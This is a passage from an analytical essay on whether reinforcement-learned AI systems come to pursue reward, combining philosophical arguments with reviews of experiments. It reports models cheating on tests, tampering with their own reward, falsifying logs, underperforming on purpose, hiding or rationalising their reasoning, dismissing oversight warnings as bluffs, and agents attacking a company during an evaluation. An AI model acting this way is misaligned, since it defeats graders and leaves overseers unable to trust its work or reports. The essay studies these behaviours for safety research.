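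The example also overstates how reliable some graders are. In a comment on AI researcher Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Lukas Finnveden says that when people rate an AI system's answers, the system can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer they will rate highest. If so, the task and the reward differ slightly in almost every episode.

### Turner's argument that reward need not become the goal

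Turner (2022) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning probably won't want reward above all else. He calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. This test is much like offering parents at the lake relief without the rescue.

Turner thinks people misunderstand what reward does. In his example, a man going out for pizza with friends thinks it will be fun to see them, remembers that the pizza shop is nearby and eventually takes a bite. The taste releases reward in his brain, which strengthens the thoughts about friends and pizza that brought him there. If he had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward would have strengthened that thought and made him a little more interested in reward itself.

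In the same way, if a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in the bin, training strengthens whatever led the robot to do so. The robot may later discover what the button does, but that by itself gives it no reason to want the button pressed. Turner expects readers to ask why the robot wouldn't think about reward early in training and so come to want it. He replies that one could equally ask why a robot working in a blue room wouldn't come to want blue walls.

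A simple calculation shows why it matters what the system is already thinking about. Suppose one adjustable number determines how often the system acts on a desire for reward instead of a desire to do the task, and it does so in a fraction *p* of episodes. In a basic method called policy gradient, each update pushes that number up, on average, in proportion to

*p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward when seeking reward − average reward when doing the task).

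With the scores of 100 and 90, the difference in average reward is 0.1. If the system seeks reward in half of its episodes, the push is 0.025. If it does so in one episode in a thousand, the push is about 0.0001, which is 250 times weaker. If it never seeks reward, there is no push, because training can't strengthen a motive that never operates, however well it would have scored.

Mathematicians have proved that some reinforcement learning methods eventually find the policy that gets the most reward. Turner replies that these proofs assume the system will try every action. A real system that did so would soon destroy itself. If the proofs applied to people, he says, a person would eventually cross the world to take the most rewarding drug.

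Turner also rejects the argument that because training selects for reward, it will produce systems that want reward. Evolution selected for fitness and didn't produce people who want fitness. If a robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and that goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching the goal, or for reaching red things, just as strongly as for getting reward.

The evolutionary example shows that a process can select for something without producing a desire for it. But people couldn't desire fitness because they had no concept of it, while an AI system may well have a concept of reward. The example of the red goal also depends on a perfect correlation. If the grader is faulty in ten episodes out of a hundred, training no longer selects equally for reward and for the task.

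Turner has since changed his mind about part of this. Developers usually first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of human text, a stage called pretraining. By the time reinforcement learning starts, the model has been trained on a great deal of text about tests, graders and rewards. In the current version of the essay, Turner says he hadn't understood in 2022 that pretraining would allow thoughts about reward so early, and that training on human ratings "may well reinforce such thoughts". He now says the question "comes down to empirics". In the calculation above, pretraining could mean *p* starts well above zero.

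Another of his arguments doesn't depend on what the system thinks about at first. Suppose a robot already wants rubbish put away, and foresees that pressing its reward button would make it care about the button instead. Less rubbish would then get put away, so it has a reason not to press. Pope makes the same point about people, most of whom wouldn't press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed someone they loved. This reasoning could protect a robot from a change it foresees, but it offers less protection against ordinary training on faulty graders, where each small success could strengthen a habit of seeking reward without the robot ever choosing to change.

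### Objections from Christiano, Byrnes and Cannell

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on Turner's essay. He expects that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it thinks will be rewarded will tend to work better than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should select for that behavior over time. He also doubts that a system would stay focused on the task because it hadn't tried everything, unless the reward matched the task perfectly in practice.

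Christiano thinks people are poor evidence for Turner's view, because human desires may not all come from learning by reward. People's desire for their children's success, for example, doesn't seem to him to fit that explanation. If evolution shaped this desire more directly, parents could want their children to be safe for the children's own sake, even if reward alone would not have taught them to.

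Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain learns, takes a position between Turner and Christiano. He describes a kind of AI system that works roughly as he thinks the brain does. One part learns to predict the world, while others learn from reward which situations are valuable. The first few times such a system succeeds at its task, it also gets reward, so it might come to want the task, the reward or both. Byrnes thinks it is hard to say in advance which. If it comes to want the task, and is intelligent enough to control what happens to it, it might avoid situations that would change what it wants. Byrnes would therefore weaken Turner's claim to say only that a system won't *necessarily* try to get as much reward as it can. When Finnveden objected that small errors in the reward would still favour reward-seeking, Byrnes agreed that they would, other things being equal, but said that other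 features of training could favour a policy that scores slightly lower.

Byrnes still isn't optimistic. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he criticises a plan to let users' feedback adjust an AI system's reward function as it learns. He thinks the plan won't work, and starts from two well-known ways training can go wrong. In specification gaming, a system gets reward in a way its designers didn't intend, as with the faulty tests. In goal misgeneralization, it learns to pursue something other than what its designers intended, even if the reward was right. So a system that doesn't want reward won't necessarily want what its designers hoped for.

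Jacob Cannell objects that a planning system able to predict how training will change it must have a model of the world, which it could also use to predict future reward. Without some other consideration, a sensible system of this kind would then pursue the reward. In 2023, Turner wrote in an added note that his essay was about "model-free" methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of planning with a model. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses whatever it predicts will bring the most reward, would seize control of its reward, but he doubts that any real trained system resembles AIXI, even in the limit.

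Whether a system seeks reward depends partly on where its planning comes from. If programmers write a procedure that predicts the reward from each action and chooses the highest, the system seeks reward because they built it to. A language model that reasons in words before it acts can also make plans, but nobody has specified what goal those plans should serve. It could use the same skill to plan how to write a working program or how to pass a test. Cannell's argument shows that such a model could pursue reward very effectively if reward were its goal, but not that reward would be its goal.

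### Several motives with the same score

Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith both take seriously the possibility that an AI system will do whatever earns reward in training, regardless of what its developers meant. Redwood Research cites Cotra's distinction between a "sycophant" and a "schemer", and Carlsmith's between "terminal" and "instrumental" training-gamers. A terminal training-gamer wants reward, or something close to it, for its own sake, while an instrumental one wants reward only as a means, for example to keep its goals from being changed so that it can pursue them later.

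In appendices to her 2022 report, on the blog Cold Takes, Cotra describes evidence that would make her less confident that training makes models use whatever abilities it rewards. Researchers would first show that a model has some ability, such as recognising red things. They would then predict that rewarding the model for approaching red things would instead make it approach purple ones, because purple is somehow more natural for gradient descent to find. Such predictions would have to come true in many different areas. Her reasoning gives grounds to expect reward-seeking to the extent that a model can predict what its graders will accept and earns more reward by doing so.

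In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a "behavioral selection model", which asks which ways of thinking would lead to their own selection during training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen's later explanation of it, describes three kinds:

- **Fitness-seekers** want reward, or influence over what the system later does, for its own sake.
- **Schemers** want that influence as a means to power, which they will use for some other long-term goal.
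- **Kludges** are collections of motives and habits that together earn a high score, such as flattering the user and writing programs that merely print the answers the tests expect.

If each kind is as good as it can be, all three behave alike in training. Selection can't favour one over another, just as it can't choose between Stich's hedonist with the fixed state and the altruist it imitates, so we need some other reason to expect one of them. Redwood Research suggests that fitness-seekers and schemers are simple in one respect, because a single goal covers every situation. But a schemer has to work out each time that seeking reward will serve its real goal. If it never needs to reach any other conclusion in training, this extra reasoning might fade away and leave a fitness-seeker. Schulz made almost the same argument about hedonistic parents with a sticky belief, whose desire for pleasure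 always led them to help anyway. In both cases, nobody knows how much of a disadvantage the extra step is.

A system that wants what its developers want could also match these scores if the developers changed the training. Redwood Research mentions "inoculation prompting", in which developers tell the system during training that it is allowed to exploit the grader. A system that wants to follow instructions could then also score 100 on the faulty tests.

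The motives matter because they can lead to different behaviour after training. Suppose the system gets access to the computer that records its score. A kludge that has learned to print "OK" may not do anything new, while a reward-seeker has a reason to change the record. A schemer might leave the record alone because changing it could reduce its chance of gaining power later. Mallen warns that the model leaves out some important influences on what AI systems want, including reflection on their goals and communication with one another. He thinks reflection might be the main cause of their motives.

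### What would correspond to pleasure?

Hedonists think parents are after their own relief, which parents can feel and remember. An AI system may have nothing similar. In the example, the tests run only after the system has read the report and written the program. The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the policy, but the policy need not observe the reward. After training ends, there may be no reward at all.

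A system can still want something it never observes, as people can want to be remembered after they die. To want reward, it would need some idea of what reward is, which a language model could get from pretraining. It might take reward to mean passing the tests, having a high score in the company's records, or maximizing the number that the algorithm actually uses. Redwood Research describes a system of the last kind that finds a way to overwrite this number, and would do so even if its program failed the tests and the records showed a low score. Redwood Research also sees "genuine ambiguity" about what a reward-seeker would do outside training. It might act as though it were still in training, in case it was.

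We might instead compare pleasure to a system's *prediction* of reward. Some training methods use a separate network, called a critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. Its estimates help adjust the policy, much as Dickinson thinks pleasure adjusts an animal's goals. But developers can discard the critic after training, and the policy may never have had access to its estimates. A language model may also predict what a grader will like and act on that prediction. Such a prediction would be more like the parent's belief that helping will bring relief than like the relief itself.

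Textbooks often ignore these differences. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto write in their standard textbook that an agent "is always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives" (quoted in Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). This reasonably describes the whole learning process, including the algorithm that adjusts the policy. But the trained policy need not be trying to increase reward, just as a parent need not be trying to leave descendants. Abel and colleagues point out that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent.

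The "reward hypothesis" is that any goal can be expressed as getting as much reward as possible. Even if this is true, it concerns how designers can describe what they want. They might describe "repair the software" perfectly with a reward function and still train a system that wants something else. As Turner has pointed out, nobody knows how to guarantee that a system will want reward either.

Reinforcement learning shapes AI systems through reward, so they resemble people as Garson's reinforcement hedonism describes them, although their training may involve no pleasure. We can find out only by studying these systems whether they also want reward, as inferential hedonists say that people want pleasure. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) doubts that even this would work, arguing that we can't measure objectively how far a system is directed at a goal. But researchers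 can use Turner's test without settling that dispute, by offering the system a choice between a working program that fails the tests and a broken one that passes, and seeing which it chooses when the tests, the records and its instructions no longer support the same choice.

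## What have trained AI systems been found to pursue?

A system that repairs software can earn the same reward in training whether it pursues working programs, some feature that usually goes with them, or the reward itself. To find out which, researchers need a case where the three come apart. Suppose that in training, programs that print "OK" have nearly always worked and passed the tests. We then offer the system three programs:

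| Program | Does it work? | Does it print "OK"? | Will it pass the tests? | What a system that chooses it probably pursues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | Working programs |
| B | No | Yes | No | A feature that used to go with success |
| C | No | No | Yes | Reward |

We can learn little from the choice unless we know what the system believes. If it wrongly expects program A to pass, it may choose A for the sake of the reward. Eric Stocks's memory-training experiment depended on people's beliefs in the same way.

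### A coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 of these levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

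In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested an agent on 50,000 new levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a program that just kept moving right, with some random jumps. The difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one level, the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping there, with the coin in view behind it. Most of the paper promotes the researchers' own remedy, but their result for the ordinary agent agrees with that of the original experiment.

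The agent was therefore pursuing something in the outside world, though not what its designers wanted. Moving right had led to the coin in every training level, so training didn't favor heading for the coin over moving right. The agent wasn't pursuing reward either, because it ran past the coin, which still carried the reward. This is only weak evidence about other systems, because the agent saw only images of the game and, unlike a language model, probably had no concept of reward.

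The experiment also bears on whether a system pursues its own prediction of reward, one candidate for the equivalent of pleasure. Langosco and colleagues found that the 'critic' part of the agents, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. They then made the wall permeable. An agent pursuing the highest estimate should have stopped at the wall, but the agents ran straight through in all 114 cases where they reached it. The policy wasn't pursuing the critic's highest estimates, even though the critic had helped to train it. Garson's reinforcement hedonism describes a similar relation between pleasure and desire.

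Sober and Wilson's principle favours a direct solution only when the substitute is an imperfect guide, and in CoinRun the end of the level was a perfect guide to the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it much more often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere. But training doesn't always remove a substitute so easily. In another of Langosco's games, a mouse trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze learned to go to the corner. When the cheese could appear in a larger area around the corner, the mouse still relied on location until that area was quite large.

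In a third game, agents earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. They resemble Tom, Stich's runner, who still wanted to run after he gave up on the Olympics. But Tom had first wanted to run as a means to something else, whereas the agents may never have represented keys as a means to anything, because training could have strengthened key-collecting directly.

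### Cheating on tests

Unlike the CoinRun agents, language models can act on the scoring process itself. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models on tasks that were easy to game and found that the models occasionally altered their own reward, which they had not learned to do in training. A fixed habit explains this poorly, because the act was new. But a broader habit of changing whatever prevents a high score would explain it just as well as a desire for reward would.

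In a November 2025 study from Anthropic, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues examined reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. They used the kind of training that companies use for real products. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite this study as evidence that models rewarded for such exploits also behave worse in situations unlike their training. They suggest that these models come to treat the grader's approval as a separate target from the task. However, telling the model that it may use the exploit, a method called inoculation prompting, partly prevents the wider misbehaviour. This suggests the misbehaviour depends on more than a desire for reward, because the same exploit can earn the same reward with or without permission.

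Cheating can also spread to new tasks. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained an openly available model on coding tasks it could game. They then evaluated it on tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so an honest solution would fail. The model's cheating rate on these tasks rose from 3% before the training to 38% after it. A learned habit could explain this increase if the new tasks looked enough like the old ones.

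Models that companies have released cheat too. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reported a higher rate of detected cheating for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested with the same set-up (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids.

The cheating was common enough to make METR's main measurement unreliable. METR was estimating the length of task that the model could complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a very wide margin of error, when it discarded the attempts that involved cheating. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this didn't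 change its conclusions.

A model that extracts a hidden answer might want a high score, or it might have a habit of looking for answers anywhere it can. It might also be trying to do the task but mistakenly think that any method is allowed. This last explanation is less plausible when the instructions forbid the method. But METR notes that the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat, so misunderstanding may explain some cases.

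An incident in July 2026 gives better evidence of flexible pursuit. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR reconstructed the agents' motive as wanting to understand how the test's scorer worked. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents tried for several days to get the scorer to accept cheats. A reflex is unlikely to produce days of research into a scorer. But understanding a scorer is only a means to a passing score, which the agents might have wanted for its own sake or for what it would bring.

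METR has urged AI companies to investigate the "motives" behind incidents like the one involving Hugging Face, and how training produced those motives, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators rely heavily on what agents write, but noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined in the Hugging Face case were spoofed.

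### Written reasoning about graders

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which may seem to reveal their motives. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, reported that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes wrote that a situation looked like a test of alignment, and that this affected how often it misbehaved. In a study OpenAI published in March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya traced this reasoning back through o3's training. They examined a stage of reinforcement learning that came before any safety training and aimed only to make the model more capable.

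During this stage, the share of alignment-test responses in which the model wrote about being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also looked for "metagaming", which they define as reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the task as described. It increased in both ability and alignment tests, sometimes even when the model's reasoning didn't get longer. Successful reward hacking remained very rare in training. Training may therefore reinforce reasoning about graders even when that reasoning doesn't lead to cheating, perhaps because guessing what a grader will check also helps a model do the task properly.

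The model then went through safety training before its release. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared a late copy from the earlier stage with the released o3:

| Test | Responses with metagaming | Responses with misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to falsify a log | 54.9% before, 2.7% after | 95.2% before, 0.7% after |
| Incentive to underperform on purpose | 23.5% before, 54.5% after | 1.7% before, 10.8% after |

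In a third test, an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. The large improvement in the first row could mean that o3 had learned to report honestly for the intended reasons, or that it had stopped writing about graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't yet know which. Similarly, METR would become more concerned if the successors of GPT-5.6 Sol showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to hide it.

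Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with OpenAI's coding assistant and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT responses. These figures cover only what models write down, and models often leave out what influenced them. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, reviewed in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), models that used hints in a question mentioned doing so in well under 20% of cases. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning can make models rely more on such hints without making them disclose this correspondingly more often.

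*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models often write down the intention to cheat when the cheat takes many steps of reasoning, but often don't when it is simple. So if a model writes nothing about reward while working out a complicated exploit, that is some evidence that reward isn't its aim, though it would be very weak evidence if the exploit were simple.

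The reason a model gives for its behaviour may not be the real one. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded two models for answering harmful requests, after first training one of them to follow a set of rules, including one against causing harm. By the end, both gave harmful answers about equally often. In 92% of these cases, the model trained on the rules argued that they didn't apply, compared with 34% for the other model. Since the two models gave harmful answers at similar rates, the arguments look more like rationalisations than causes. A comment on the LessWrong version of OpenAI's study, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation and oversight*, describes something similar in o3, which often reasoned that a misaligned action was what its developers really wanted.

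Højmark and colleagues describe two results that Anthropic obtained by looking inside its models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though neither the prompt nor the model's writing had mentioned grading. In a later model, Claude Fable 5, researchers weakened the internal representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the representation must have been helping it earn reward. That result doesn't establish that the model wanted reward, because a model that wanted to complete the task could also use information about how graders judge its work.

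### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI wanted a test that didn't depend on what models write. They generated thousands of documents about an imaginary world in which a grader rewards one thing and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If each copy then does what it believes the grader rewards, beliefs about the grader must be affecting its choices. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate.

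The second authority is essential because a model that wants to please users may learn that graders reward a certain style, infer that users like it too, and adopt it for the users' sake. If the documents make clear that users want the opposite, a desire to please users no longer explains why the model adopts the style.

Most of the preferences were about trivial matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues first applied it to models they had trained to please a particular authority. It correctly identified the models trained to please the grader or OpenAI's leadership, but did less well with the one trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

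They then tested four copies of o3 saved at different points in its capabilities training. The grader's influence on programming style grew as training went on, while the balance between the other authorities changed much less. A further test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then had to choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. These are the proportions of cases in which it broke the promise:

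| | Believes the grader rewards completing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Early copy | 40% | 24% |
| Late copy | 87% | 9% |

The late copy broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned anything from the documents. It broke the promise about as often after learning that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, but almost stopped after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. A fixed habit of breaking promises would not have changed so much. The copy also doesn't seem to have been pursuing the task by a bad route, because the task was the same in both cases. This result is much better evidence of reward-seeking than cheating alone would be. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a test that involved falsifying reports.

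They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit programming tests. On one measure of programming style, this training increased the grader's influence from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents didn't mention the exploits the models had learned, so at least gpt-oss-120b seems to have become sensitive to graders in general. Kimi K2.5 may have learned mostly habits, but the documents were about OpenAI, which didn't make Kimi, and this may have weakened their effect.

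The evidence about how reward-seeking grows comes from a single training run of one fairly old model, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents might also have changed more than the models' beliefs about graders. The test can also fail if a model recognises it. Højmark and colleagues describe a case where GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test, and followed the user. We can't tell from that choice whether it was trying to help the user or to pass the test.

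### Habits, reward and later influence

Other behaviour looks more like habit. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a post on LessWrong, distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". When people use Anthropic's Claude Opus for real work, it sometimes tries to make its work look more successful than it is. According to the post, it is easy to get the model to recognise that a user dislikes this, but nearly impossible to get it to stop. A system that wanted the user's approval, or even the approval of an easily fooled judge, should change its behaviour once it learned what the user disliked.

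A researcher who worked on the belief test replied that it shows models adapting to what they think graders will reward. The post's author accepts this and argues that what a model does depends on the situation. The two findings are compatible, since Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in some situations but not others. A commenter suggests that the graders may explain the difference. A model can often guess what a simple grader rewards and exploit it. If the grader applies many criteria to realistic work, the easiest way to score well may be to do what the user wants.

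A model that wants reward for its own sake and one that wants it for later influence would both follow the grader, so the belief test can't distinguish them. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler test, in which a model's instructions conflict with a hint about what earns reward. The late copy of o3 followed the hint more often than the early copy or the released model did. It sometimes did so even when the instructions warned that people would review its reasoning, in some cases after concluding that the warning was a bluff.

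One commenter took this as a sign that the model wanted little more than reward for the task in front of it, since a schemer would avoid revealing itself so easily. The post's author disagreed, because the model had not yet had any safety training and so had little reason to think that being caught would harm it. A schemer's reasoning about power could also have faded during training, as Redwood Research suggested. The author doubted that this model was capable enough to pursue a hidden long-term goal consistently, but said of its motive that "we can't tell what it is".
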